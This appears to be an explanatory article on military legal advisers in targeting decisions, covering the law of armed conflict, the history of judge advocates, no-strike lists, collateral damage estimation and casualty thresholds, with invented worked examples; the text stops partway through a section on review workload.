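# Military legal advisers in targeting decisions

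## What a legal adviser in a targeting cell is, and where the role came from

A military legal adviser is a lawyer, usually a uniformed officer, who advises a commander on the law. Many armed forces place these lawyers in their operations rooms, near the commanders who approve air strikes and artillery fire. Before an attack, the commander asks the lawyer whether it would be lawful. The lawyer gives an opinion, and the commander decides whether to proceed.

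*Training Army Judge Advocates to Advise Commanders as Operational Law Attorneys* (DiMeglio, 2013) describes a hypothetical but typical case. Late at night at a base in a war zone, a battalion commander phones the lawyer for the brigade above him. His drone is filming three people in local dress digging with shovels beside a road while civilian cars drive past. Insurgents in the area bury bombs by the roadside at night, but villagers also dig irrigation ditches there at night because the insurgents harass them by day. The commander has artillery within range but no troops close enough to check, and the diggers will probably leave within minutes. He is reasonably certain of what the pictures show and wants to know whether he may fire. DiMeglio, who taught at the US Army's law school, concludes that on these facts a lawyer could reasonably advise the commander either way.

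The US armed forces call their uniformed lawyers judge advocates, or JAGs. The senior one on a commander's staff is the staff judge advocate. For air strikes, much of their work takes place in the targeting cell of an air operations centre, the headquarters from which a commander runs an air campaign. The cell is the group of officers who choose, check and approve targets for the commander. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, set out in *Legal Support* (2020), the lawyers serve the whole centre. They review the long-range strategy, then the daily list of targets and weapons, and then the attacks on targets that turn up while aircraft are already flying. Staffs prepare planned strikes over days, weeks or months, which is called deliberate targeting. In dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear during operations, they have hours, minutes or seconds to decide. Paralegals help with both,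 but only a judge advocate may give a legal opinion.

Orders in the US system run from the president to the secretary of defense, then to eleven combatant commanders and down through their units. Judge advocates advise commanders at almost every level of that chain. The top lawyer of each service, the Judge Advocate General, is outside it. *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Judge Advocates General recruit, train and equip the lawyers and advise the heads of their services, but give no operational advice to commanders in the field. The lawyer who takes the night call in DiMeglio's example is therefore on the brigade commander's staff, although under the Army's professional rules the lawyer's client is the Army, not the commander.

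### The rules the adviser applies

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the set of international rules on how war may be fought. Some are in treaties, chiefly the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977. Others are customary law, which binds states because they follow it in practice and accept it as law. In *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka*, Schmitt (2024) and a group that included military lawyers from the United States, Israel, the Netherlands and Britain applied the targeting rules to an imaginary war. The group's conclusions and disagreements are equally useful.

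An attacker may strike an object only if it is a military objective. To qualify, the object must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school gymnasium is normally a civilian object, but it contributes to military action by its use if fighters store attack drones there. The word "definite" excludes speculative advantages.

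The wider principle behind that test is distinction, which requires attackers always to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones. They may attack a soldier because of his status alone. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. A civilian who shoots at a patrol loses that protection, while one who buys war bonds keeps it. Governments and experts disagree about the cases in between. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of this law, reads "direct" narrowly and leaves out people who make roadside bombs. The United States counts acts that effectively and substantially contribute to an enemy's ability to operate. It also holds that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, whereas the ICRC would limit this to members with a continuous combat function.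 Competent advisers from different institutions could therefore disagree about whether the same bomb-maker may be attacked.

The three diggers present a problem more of fact than of law. Positive identification is the required degree of certainty that a target is what it is thought to be, and here it depends on whether the diggers are making room for a bomb or for water. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume civilian status in case of doubt. The July 2023 update of the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual similarly requires US forces to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Neither text sets a percentage. Schmitt describes the certainty required as dependent on context, with no set threshold, and DiMeglio likewise finds no consensus on how sure a commander must be. The presumption helps most when nothing points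 to hostile intent. Digging at night on a road where insurgents plant bombs is some indication of it, and reasonable lawyers can differ over whether it is enough.

Once there is a lawful target, the attacker must take precautions, including checking the target, choosing weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians, warning them where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the facts change. If a small bomb will destroy a weapons store as surely as a large one, the commander should use the small one. Where two targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians less. These duties extend only to what is feasible, meaning practicable given humanitarian considerations and military ones, including the risk to the attacker's own troops. Additional Protocol I requires "all feasible precautions" in the choice of weapons and tactics. The United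 States accepts a customary duty to take feasible precautions but not the word "all".

The last rule, proportionality, forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Flattening a full apartment block to kill one lookout would break the rule, but destroying a large ammunition depot and damaging the empty house next to it almost certainly would not. Schmitt stresses that "excessive" means a significant imbalance between harm and advantage; the rule does not require the two to balance evenly. Lawyers judge the commander on the information he had at the time, not on how the strike turned out. They disagree on how far to count indirect effects, such as the later consequences of losing a power supply, but the case for including an effect weakens as it becomes more remote.

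In the roadside case, these two rules concern the people in passing cars rather than the diggers. The commander might wait for a gap in the traffic. If he cannot, he has to weigh the likely deaths of passing drivers against the value of stopping one bomb, which may not exist.

### Law, rules of engagement and policy

The battalion commander in DiMeglio's example asks for advice "based on the Rules of Engagement", which is a different question from whether the law allows the strike. Rules of engagement are orders on when and how forces may use force. *Rules of Engagement (2020)*, a chapter in the US Army's handbook for operational lawyers, describes them as commanders' tools for regulating the use of force. The general American set, called the standing rules, dated from June 2005 and was still current when the chapter appeared. The rules belong to the commander, though judge advocates help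 draft them and teach them to troops.

Westbury (2026), in *1923-2023*, a history of the Royal Air Force's lawyers written by one of them, traces the term "rules of engagement" to 1954. After dogfights between American and Soviet aircraft, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff issued an "Intercept and Engagement Instruction", and the officers who administered it began to use the term for its contents.

Such orders usually combine military and political needs. They can never permit what the law forbids, as the International Institute of Humanitarian Law notes in its handbook, but they are often stricter than the law. Westbury explains that the law settles whether a force *could* strike a target, while the rules of engagement settle whether it *should*. Afghanistan is the standard example. As civilian deaths became a political problem there, governments pressed for few or none, and according to Westbury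 the resulting rules went far beyond what the law of armed conflict required.

A strike may be lawful and within the rules of engagement but still be bad policy, because it is likely to lose a government its allies or damage its reputation. In Britain, a civilian policy adviser from the Ministry of Defence handles this question and sits with the lawyer on the board that clears planned targets. Westbury believes that the arrangement is unique to Britain. American judge advocates often cover both law and policy themselves, and Baker and colleagues expect them to distinguish what the law requires from what is merely prudent. The distinction matters because an adviser's "no" can mean that the strike would break the law, break an order, or be unwise. A superior can change the order and a commander may accept the risk of an unwise strike, but nobody in the chain of command can waive the law.

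### Article 82

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, is the only treaty provision that deals specifically with these lawyers. It requires states to make sure at all times that legal advisers are available, "when necessary", to advise commanders "at the appropriate level" on how to apply the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol, and on what to teach the troops about them. Parties to a conflict have the same duty during the conflict.

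The drafters defined neither phrase. The article does not mention targeting, list the decisions that need a lawyer, or require the commander to follow the advice or even ask for it. The ICRC's *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, a 2021 guide for governments, accepts that practice varies widely as a result. Some states appoint advisers at nearly every level of command, some only at higher headquarters and military academies, and others call on them as needed. The advisers may be civilians or soldiers. In the ICRC's view, states must have legal advisers, but the loose wording lets them decide how many to have and where to put them.

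The ICRC also regards the duty as customary law, in civil wars as well as wars between states. Custom would bind even the military powers that are not parties to the Protocol, among them the United States, Israel, Iran and India. The United States has published objections to parts of the ICRC's study of customary law, but its own orders go further than the treaty on this point. DiMeglio records that a Pentagon directive required qualified legal advisers at all levels of command, for both the planning and the execution of operations. Armed groups have no explicit treaty duty to employ lawyers, but that does not excuse any violation they commit.

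### From courts-martial to the operations room

Armies had lawyers long before those lawyers advised on targets. George Washington appointed his first judge advocate, William Tudor, 26 days after taking command in 1775. For most of the next two centuries such officers dealt mainly with discipline, and commanders applied the law of war themselves, if anyone did. Britain created the Royal Air Force's legal branch in 1923 to handle courts-martial, police reports and airmen's personal legal troubles, and the job hardly changed for fifty years. The Second World War mostly added to the same work. The RAF held 3,800 courts-martial between September 1944 and August 1945, compared with 219 in the last year of peace.

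The American experience was similar. Craig Jones, a geographer at Newcastle University, interviewed more than 60 military lawyers, commanders and other personnel. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*, he quotes an Army judge advocate's memory of that war: "We were far down the line from the man who pulled the trigger." The Army had classed its lawyers with the supply services. In Vietnam, the doors to the air control rooms where officers chose targets were locked to judge advocates.

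The change began with the My Lai massacre of March 1968, in which American soldiers killed more than 300 civilians. The Army's inquiry, under Lieutenant General William Peers, found that poor training in the law of war was one of the causes. Soldiers had received some instruction, but a senior American commander in Vietnam described it as "abstract and academic, rather than concrete and practical". In November 1974 the Department of Defense set up a law of war programme across all the services, led by the Army's lawyers. It gave judge advocates a part in training and in drafting rules of engagement. Similarly, RAF lawyers in Britain met in London in 1972 to discuss the shortcomings of their own system, in which officers received a single short lecture on the subject from instructors who were not lawyers. Article 82 therefore confirmed a change already under way.

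Lawyers also wanted to show commanders what the law permitted. Many officers came home from Vietnam convinced that the law of war had restricted them too much and helped to lose the war. Military lawyers replied that most of the restrictions these officers resented had been political, and that the law gave armies rights as well as duties. This argument led to operational law, a new field in the 1980s that combined the law of armed conflict with all other law that affects military operations. Its founders promoted the law as a "force multiplier". In Platform's *Law and Urban Warfare*, Jones argues that the lawyers have succeeded since then partly because they are skilled at finding reasonable interpretations that do not unduly slow operations down. From the start, then, the job involved both restraining violence and telling commanders that they could do things they had believed to be illegal.

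British Army lawyers deployed to the Falklands in 1982, and the US invasion of Grenada a year later persuaded the American army that it would regularly need lawyers on operations. The 1991 Gulf War was the first in which legal advisers systematically reviewed air targets. They went through the files on planned targets in Iraq, working in places from Central Command's headquarters in Florida to bunkers in Riyadh. One air planner, however, had a lawyer removed from the targeting cell. The RAF sent two legal officers to Riyadh, its first on any operation, and by the end of the decade British forces routinely had a lawyer in the air operations centre.

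After 2001, much of the air war over Iraq and Afghanistan was run from the American-led centre at Al Udeid air base in Qatar, where lawyers from the United States and its allies reviewed targets around the clock. Commanders eventually moved the American lawyers' sleeping quarters to within minutes of the operations floor. Israel's military also came to rely more on lawyers over roughly the same period. A former Israeli military lawyer told Jones that a lawyer in an operational planning meeting was "unheard of" in the 1990s, and that the army now cannot move without them. Australia, Canada, France and the Netherlands also use legal advisers in targeting. Much of this recent history comes from the lawyers themselves, who may overstate their own importance, but it is hard to dispute that lawyers who were once locked out now work close to operations.

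### Numbers and training

Despite this influence, there are few military lawyers. Baker and colleagues count about 5,000 judge advocates on active duty in the US forces, or roughly one for every 260 service members. Only some of them work on targeting. The rest prosecute and defend soldiers, review contracts, draft wills and settle disputes with landlords. In 2025 the Trump administration also lent military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges and special assistant US attorneys. Ioanes (2026) puts the number at roughly 600 in *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*, but Novelly (2026) reports only "dozens" in *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs in civilian roles*. Six hundred would equal about one in eight of the active-duty total.

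A new Army judge advocate is usually a recent law graduate with little or no military experience. As DiMeglio described the system in 2013, the basic course lasted twelve and a half weeks and included 50 hours of international and operational law. It ended with a one-day exercise, the "Gauntlet", in which students patrolled an outdoor course, met role-players who raised legal problems, and then briefed a mock commander for forty minutes. The briefing was meant to teach them to give a commander a clear recommendation quickly instead of a law-school answer. After five to eight years of service, officers could return for a ten-month graduate course with a further 74 hours on the law of armed conflict and operations.

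DiMeglio, who ran the department that taught these classes, thinks that together with exercises and field experience they prepare lawyers well for decisions like the one about the diggers. New lawyers do not normally advise on operations in their first posting, which gives them some time to learn. But fifty hours is little more than a working week, and much depends on what an officer does afterwards. A more critical commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, says that American judge advocates have limited exposure to operational law. It also warns that US forces are poorly trained in how the targeting rules differ at sea, where a war over Taiwan would largely take place.

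## How a lawyer reviews a planned strike

A lawyer who reviews a planned strike works from a file and usually has much more time than the commander watching the diggers, who had minutes to decide. Jones's *In good faith* describes the lawyers' part in deliberate targeting as extensive and highly routine, and says that they may review the same target several times.

*Legal Perspective from the EUCOM Targeting Cell* is a first-hand account by Tony Montgomery, who was deputy staff judge advocate at US European Command during NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. He was also the legal member of the group that reviewed all fixed targets. In July 1998, about eight months before the bombing began, he attended one of the first meetings of the planning group. Planners drew up a set of targets for each possible course of action and kept revising the sets as war became more likely.

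Montgomery describes much of the lawyer's work as finding assumptions. A file on a target mixes facts with guesses about the weather, the weapon's effectiveness, the presence of people and the enemy's reaction. These guesses usually become apparent only after somebody has sifted the facts. The lawyer should speak up when a guess goes beyond what a reasonable person would accept. Montgomery expects commanders to be reasonable in uncovering the facts, not clairvoyant. He also insists that lawyers neither approve nor disapprove targets.

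### From nomination to approval

Analysts begin by nominating a target, such as a building they believe to be an enemy headquarters, and opening a target folder on it. The folder holds the building's coordinates, an image with its outline marked, a description of what each part is for, and the supporting intelligence. The lawyer first asks whether the building is a military objective. This is part of a wider check called validation, in which the staff confirms that the target fits the commander's aims, the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement.

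A target that passes goes on the joint target list. Some lawful targets need special handling, perhaps because an attack would destroy a source of intelligence or pollute a river. These go on a restricted list, which records the limits on any attack and who must approve it. If the staff cannot confirm that a target is valid, work on it stops.

The staff also checks the target against the no-strike list, a database of places that forces must not attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the most detailed public account of the American system, divides these places into two categories. The more sensitive one includes embassies, places of worship, hospitals, schools, refugee camps, prisons, dams above civilian areas, plants that could release poisons, and sites that support astronauts. The other includes homes, markets, stadiums,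 power and water systems, banks and food stores. The regional combatant commander approves the list after consulting his staff, who normally include the staff judge advocate.

A building on the no-strike list can sometimes be attacked. If fighters are storing weapons in a listed school, the combatant commander or his delegate can remove the school from the list. Troops under fire from a listed building do not have to wait for its removal before firing back. If fighters misuse a hospital, it keeps its protection until the attacker has given a warning, with reasonable time to act on it where appropriate, and the enemy has ignored it. A building's absence from the list does not make it a lawful target, so analysts still have to search images for unlisted civilian objects. Those images should normally be no more than 90 days old.

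Weapons planners then propose a bomb, a fuse and an aim point, and an analyst estimates the civilian harm that combination would cause. The lawyer can now see the estimate, a marked image and the assumptions behind both. The lawyer considers whether a different weapon, hour or aim point could achieve the same result with less harm and, if not, whether the remaining harm is excessive.

The file goes next to the officer with authority to approve the strike. The lawyer gives an opinion, which can be as short as "No legal objection", as in one case Jones describes. The commander then decides. Shortly before the attack, the staff must identify the target again and check it against the latest no-strike list, because a lawful target may become a shelter within a couple of months.

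### The collateral damage estimate

A collateral damage estimate is a standard calculation of the civilian harm a weapon is likely to cause at a particular target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an earlier edition of the American instruction, includes the method's five levels. A classified edition has since replaced the 2015 edition, so details may have changed.

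The analyst first draws a circle around the target. Its radius is the distance beyond which the weapon's risk to civilians falls below a set level, based on weapons tests, combat observations and computer models. If the circle contains no civilian objects, the estimate is "low" and the analysis normally stops. If it contains any, the analyst moves up a level, where a narrower choice of weapon usually allows a smaller circle.

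The radius includes an allowance for two errors. Delivery error is the distance from the aim point within which 90 per cent of weapons should land. Target location error is the distance within which the target's true position should lie 90 per cent of the time. The allowance is the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of 6 and 8 metres give 10 metres. The published tables combine this allowance with the reach of the blast or fragments.

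| Level | What the analyst adds | What a "low" result permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Confirms identification and authority; looks for civilian uses of the target and for chemical or environmental hazards; draws one very large circle | Almost any conventional US weapon |
| 2. General | Assumes a guided weapon without choosing which | Almost any guided weapon |
| 3. Weapon choice | Chooses a warhead, fuse and means of delivery; can also assess unguided bombs and artillery | The chosen combination, or a guided warhead with a smaller radius |
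| 4. Refined | Considers how nearby buildings would withstand blast; normally requires bombs to explode underground or inside the target | The chosen weapon with those restrictions |
| 5. Casualties | Estimates how many civilians the strike would hurt by day, by night and during special events | A strike at the times when the estimate does not exceed the casualty threshold |

The test of acceptable risk changes at Level 4. At the first three levels, a person standing in the open in a summer-weight uniform must have less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors and requires less than 1 per cent structural damage to their buildings. If a known outdoor gathering place lies inside the Level 3 circle, the analyst must go on to Level 5.

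Extra precautions, such as restrictions on the weapon or fuse, can also make an attack more likely to fail or put the aircrew at greater risk. Commanders have to weigh these risks against the risk to civilians.

Some targets need a Level 5 estimate regardless of the earlier results. They include dual-use facilities, such as a power station that supplies both an army and a town, and sites where the enemy is holding civilians as shields. The analyst makes this calculation for each affected building:

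**Casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor**

The affected area is the total floor space multiplied by the share of the building inside the relevant radius, rounded to the nearest 5 per cent. Population figures come from a table for the country or region, with separate entries for building types such as homes, schools and offices. The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For people indoors, it is 1 if any part of the building is within the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if the building is only within the outer half. The analyst adds up the casualty estimates for all the buildings, includes any human shields, and rounds up. Under the instruction, casualties include the wounded as well as the dead.

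The method does not count passing cars or pedestrians whose presence nobody can predict, so it would leave the drivers in the roadside case out of the total. It also assumes that weapons work as designed and ignores secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition or fuel at the target. Attacks with tank guns and most aircraft guns do not require an estimate, although the law still applies to them.

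### The casualty threshold

The casualty threshold is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher-level approval. American forces called it the non-combatant cut-off value and compared it with the broader casualty figure from Level 5. Under the 2015 instruction, a commander could approve a strike if that figure was at or below the threshold. A strike above it needed approval from the secretary of defense or the president, unless they had delegated the decision.

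Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, told the trade publication Defense Daily that the idea arose from a missed chance on 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. An armed drone had found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, leaving his house in Kandahar with four people around him. Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell, was sure the four were bodyguards. A lawyer at Central Command's headquarters in Florida said nobody could prove it, and the general in charge held fire. Omar drove away, and American forces never caught him.

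According to Gersten, Central Command held a conference some months later to set numbers in advance, mainly so that commanders could answer lawyers' objections. This is one participant's memory, and Gersten clearly disliked the lawyers' part in the episode. If he is right, the threshold began partly as a way to limit legal objections. A limit of six would have let the general approve the strike even if all four companions were civilians, but it would not have settled whether four deaths were excessive for the chance to kill Omar.

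The limit on civilian deaths varied widely. It was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. For much of Barack Obama's presidency it was zero for most targets, until looser rules took effect at the end of 2016. It also depended on the target's importance. Gersten gave 30 as the figure for Osama bin Laden and zero as typical for a low-level commander. McDonell (2017) wrote that the limit also varied by region for political reasons. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* reported that a coalition strike at Hatra, in Iraq, had killed civilians despite a limit of zero.

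Accounts differ on how much the threshold slowed operations. Adams (2017) argued that a decision could take days at the highest levels of government when operators had only minutes. Gersten, who helped run the campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and 2016, remembered getting approval much faster. He would wake General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15, and Austin always told him to do what he thought best. Both accounts may be accurate for different strikes, but if Austin always deferred to Gersten, his approval provided little independent scrutiny.

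The Pentagon dropped the number from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman later said it had been neither "effective or useful". In 2021 officials were working on a new policy on civilian harm, and it was unclear whether they would restore the number or adopt a non-numerical substitute. The edition of the instruction that removed the number is classified, so outsiders don't know exactly what now requires a strike to be referred to a higher headquarters.

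Opinion on its removal was split. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, said that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians and made commanders think about people they could not see. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, replied that a limit of zero went far beyond the law and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Both can be right, because a rule can save civilians near a target and also prolong a war that kills others.

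The threshold differs from a test of proportionality because it is a fixed number of people, whereas proportionality compares expected civilian harm with the military advantage of a particular attack. Proportionality also covers damage to civilian property, which a casualty count omits. Depending on the target's importance, a strike expected to kill three civilians may be unlawful and one expected to kill twelve may be lawful.

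The 2015 instruction makes it easy to confuse whether the harm is excessive with whether the decision must go to a higher level. The last of its five basic questions covers both issues, but the version in the chapter on casualty estimates covers only the second.

### An invented example

The following strike and all its figures are invented. An enemy brigade has its command post in a house at the edge of a town. Radio intercepts and drone footage show its staff working there day and night, and they are expected to stay for three days. The brigade is preparing an attack on a friendly position. No civilians are in the house, but an office building next door has 10,000 square feet of floor space.

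Planners offer the commander a choice between dropping a large bomb at midday and a small one at two in the morning. The large bomb's radius covers 60 per cent of the offices and the small bomb's covers 30 per cent. The offices hold two people per 1,000 square feet by day and one by night. The inner half of each radius touches the building, so the casualty factor is 1. For simplicity, the example treats every casualty as a death.

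| | Large bomb | Small bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 6 × 2 × 1 = **12** | 3 × 2 × 1 = **6** |
| Night | 6 × 1 × 1 = **6** | 3 × 1 × 1 = **3** |

The commander's threshold is 5. Changing only the bomb or only the hour leaves the estimate at 6, so he would need both changes to approve the strike himself.

The first legal question is whether the house is a military objective. This is easy to answer here because a working command post is military in nature and destroying it would disrupt the coming attack. The lawyer mainly needs to know how recent the intelligence is and whether the staff could already have left.

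The choice between the two options depends on the duty to take feasible precautions. If the small bomb will destroy the post as reliably, and its staff will still be there at night, waiting should save nine lives with little military disadvantage. The daytime strike would then be unlawful while the night option remains feasible, even if twelve deaths would not have been excessive. The lawyer should also ask whether the bomb could be aimed at a point on the far side of the house. The circumstances may not permit a warning, because it would probably let the brigade staff escape.

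That leaves proportionality for the night strike. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025) lists factors that commanders commonly use to judge advantage, among them the stage of the operation, the risk to their troops and the target's importance to the enemy's plans. A headquarters about to direct an attack scores highly on all of these. Three expected deaths are serious, but most advisers would probably not call them excessive here. The lawyer might write:

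> The house is a military objective because the enemy brigade is using it as a command post, and footage from the past hour shows its staff still inside. I object to the daytime strike. Planners say the small bomb will destroy the post just as reliably tonight, with 3 expected civilian deaths instead of 12. Because that option is feasible, the law requires you to prefer it. I have no legal objection to the night strike. I do not consider 3 deaths excessive in relation to disabling this headquarters before its attack, though I have relied on your operations staff for the value of the target. Apart from the question of lawfulness, you have authority to approve the strike because the estimate is below your threshold of 5. Before release, confirm that the brigade staff are still in the house and that only the usual night shift is in the offices. If displaced families are sleeping there, stop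 and call me. Also call me if the post looks likely to move before dark.

If the post does prepare to move at dusk, the commander can no longer strike at night and must consider the small bomb by day, with six expected deaths, before the large one. Six exceeds his threshold, so he must send the request to a superior, whose lawyer still has to ask whether six deaths are excessive.

### Where experienced advisers agree and where the law runs out

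The group Schmitt convened worked through harder cases than this one. Its eight situations include tunnels, cyber infrastructure, an armed group's sources of funding, human shields in city fighting and a militia's food distribution network. Members had faced some of the eight in real conflicts, and between them they had served at every level of command involved in targeting decisions.

An adviser must first establish what kind of conflict it is, because that determines which rules apply. In one fictional scenario, the states of Tanaka and Gregoria are fighting each other, and Tanaka is also fighting a militia that Gregoria helps with money and occasional coordination. The analysis treats these as two separate conflicts because Gregoria's support falls short of "overall control" of the militia. Overall control would have turned the second conflict into one between states.

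The test for military objectives is also clear in ordinary cases. Weapons stores, military communications sites and command posts qualify by their nature. Other objects can qualify if their contribution to military action is "actual and discernible", even if their link to combat is neither direct nor significant. This requirement is fairly easy to meet, which is why lawyers may seriously discuss a food network as a possible target. However, destroying the object must also offer a definite military advantage.

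There is less agreement when the applicable law depends on who is fighting. Gregoria has joined Additional Protocol I and Tanaka has not, so the Protocol's rules apply between them only where they reflect customary international law, and states dispute parts of that law. States also differ over what to do when it is unclear whether someone is a civilian. Britain, for example, accepts the Protocol's presumption of civilian status but holds that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

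Proportionality has no agreed formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. The Lieber Institute article gives the example of an enemy tank beside civilian homes. If the tank is holding up an advancing battalion of about 1,000 soldiers, destroying it may be proportionate despite the expected deaths in the homes. If the same battalion is spread out in defence around a town, the tank matters less, and the same expected deaths may be excessive.

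That approach is sensible, but it gives commanders a lot of discretion. The US view, as the article explains it, allows them to judge military advantage in the full context of the war strategy, and a wide enough context can make almost any target look important. The advantage must still be concrete and direct, and a lawyer can demand an explanation of how the attack would produce it. The law sets no figure for how many civilian deaths a given advantage can justify, and in experiments, experts given the same facts have reached very different answers.

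Schmitt's study presents the group's general approach and reports that one or more members sometimes disagreed. This makes it a weak measure of how often experienced advisers would reach the same answer, though it is a good guide to how they reason.

### What the lawyer cannot check from the file

The lawyer rarely gathers any of the intelligence in the folder. If analysts have mistaken a family home for a command post, the strike will kill the wrong people even if every later step is correct. According to a footnote in the 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentifying the target. The collateral damage analyst only confirms that someone else has identified the target, so even an excellent estimate offers little protection against this error.

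Military advantage is also partly a forecast, usually made by the staff who want the strike. Planners of the Kosovo campaign hoped that hitting selected links in the enemy's system would have wider effects, but Montgomery observed in 1999 that the ability to hit targets accurately had advanced faster than the understanding of which ones would produce the desired result. A lawyer can ask the staff for their reasoning but will rarely know enough to offer an alternative.

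The estimates look more exact than they are. In the invented example, if only the outer half of the small bomb's radius reached the offices, the casualty factor would fall to 0.25 and the estimate would drop from 3 to 1. If displaced people doubled the number in the building at night, the estimate would rise to 6. Under the instruction, staffs must never present a Level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count", but a commander comparing 3 with a threshold of 5 may easily treat it as one.

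The accuracy of the estimates in practice is also unclear. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting for Iraq in 2003, told Defense Daily that his team had used old census figures. He said the Pentagon never checked expected deaths against actual ones, partly because it had stopped investigating on the ground. The Pentagon answered that isolating the effect of one estimating tool was generally impractical because so many factors affect civilian casualties.

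Larry Lewis, who worked on a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed, saying that predicted and actual harm did differ. His argument is better, because testing a forecast requires only comparing it with a reliable count of the dead, not proving that it saved lives. Defense Daily reported that recalibrating the estimates could free commanders to act where they are too high and correct them where they are too low.

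A strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 combined several of these weaknesses. American forces dropped a bomb of about 500 pounds on a building to kill two Islamic State snipers on its second floor. They used a delayed fuse, a standard way to limit harm outside a target. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. A Dutch strike on a bomb factory at Hawija, also in Iraq, had set off a similar secondary explosion in 2015. In Mosul, bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would not have approved the strike if he had known about them.

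## How a lawyer reviews a strike in minutes or seconds

In dynamic targeting, the lawyer usually has no target folder. A patrol or an aircraft reports a possible target, the staff looks at it on a screen, and the commander asks aloud whether he may attack. The legal rules are the same as for a planned strike, but everyone involved has less information and less time.

Végh, in *A Five-Step Legal Assessment in the Joint Targeting Process*, divides a full review into five questions. Three concern the target, proportionality and precautions. The other two are which law applies, given the place and the enemy, and whether the law restricts the chosen weapon. Végh, a legal officer in the Hungarian armed forces, had in mind a six-phase planning cycle with a lawyer present throughout. A lawyer on a dynamic strike faces the same questions but can usually settle those about the applicable law and the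 weapons before the shift begins, because the legal character of a war rarely changes overnight and the aircraft overhead carry known weapons. The target, the likely harm and the precautions depend on what is happening on the ground at that moment.

The intelligence on dynamic targets is also worse. Military lawyers told Jones, for his Lieber Institute article, that they were "fact happy" about planned targets, meaning confident in the intelligence, but they often admitted serious gaps on dynamic ones. Jones writes that in cities, staffs still estimate collateral damage and weigh proportionality before a fast strike, but they routinely cut both short. Better surveillance now lets forces find and hit a target in hours or minutes instead of weeks or months, which leaves the lawyer no time for a second opinion.

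Lawyers have adapted by giving the conclusion first, which the military calls BLUF, for "bottom line up front". The commander may have to act on the first sentence, so the reasons come afterwards, if at all. In the case of the roadside diggers, a lawyer might say, "You can fire if the cars have passed and you're sure they're planting a bomb. I can't tell that from the video." This invented answer takes about five seconds to say but includes a condition, a precaution and a warning about the evidence.

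Liddick (2021), in *No Legal Objection, Per Se*, describes giving such advice as legal adviser to an American special operations task force. He slept in his uniform beside a pager, which woke him at about five one morning. One of the task force's men had just died in a firefight. About four hours later, Liddick was watching three people on a screen, two of them on bicycles and one perhaps a boy. The staff believed that the three had taken part in the firefight or at least sympathised with the other side. About twenty people were waiting for his answer. When the commander asked whether he had any issues, he replied "No legal objection", although his intuition was to be patient.

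Sympathy alone would not have made the three people lawful targets. Liddick does not give the evidence for either belief, so readers cannot judge whether his answer was right. He writes that he will never know for certain whether the three deserved to die, and he wonders whether he could have saved innocent people by insisting on something different. He says his answers on such strikes took seconds, though much more time had passed since the pager went off.

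### The table tennis paddles

At a special operations headquarters in Baghdad during the war against Islamic State, lawyers, the controllers who direct aircraft onto targets and other specialists each had to approve a strike, according to Jones's Lieber Institute article. Each held a table tennis paddle that was green on one side and red on the other. The commander, who cleared many thousands of strikes in Iraq, authorised an attack once every paddle showed green. "Sometimes it took seconds," a military official who had worked there told Jones.

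The paddles saved time because the specialists worked in parallel. In a hypothetical case, the intelligence officer needs 50 seconds, the air controller 40, the weapons officer 60 and the lawyer 45. The commander would wait 195 seconds if they worked one after another, but only 60 if they all started together, because a parallel review takes only as long as the slowest specialist needs.

Working in parallel also has drawbacks. The lawyer needs the weapons officer's estimate of civilian harm to judge whether that harm would be excessive, so a lawyer who turns the paddle before hearing it is relying on a guess. The paddle cannot show approval on condition that a smaller bomb is used, so someone has to say that aloud while everyone else is trying to finish.

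Strikes in Baghdad also had to meet set criteria before anybody raised a paddle. If the criteria are good, a few seconds may be enough to confirm that a familiar kind of target meets them. The staff has to notice when a target is unfamiliar and needs more thought.

### How much of the work is dynamic

Fast reviews are the norm. According to Jones, about 85 per cent of targets were dynamic in the American-led campaign against Islamic State that began in 2014. He cautions that American airstrike statistics are hard to divide into planned and unplanned strikes, but those for Iraq and Afghanistan include much close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops. Afghan commanders relied on this support until American forces left. One lawyer told Jones that he had advised on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan alone.

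The number of requests limits how carefully a lawyer can review each one. As an invented example, suppose that a single lawyer covers a 12-hour shift and receives 40 requests. Twelve hours is 720 minutes, which leaves at most 18 minutes for each:

**720 minutes ÷ 40 requests = 18 minutes per request**

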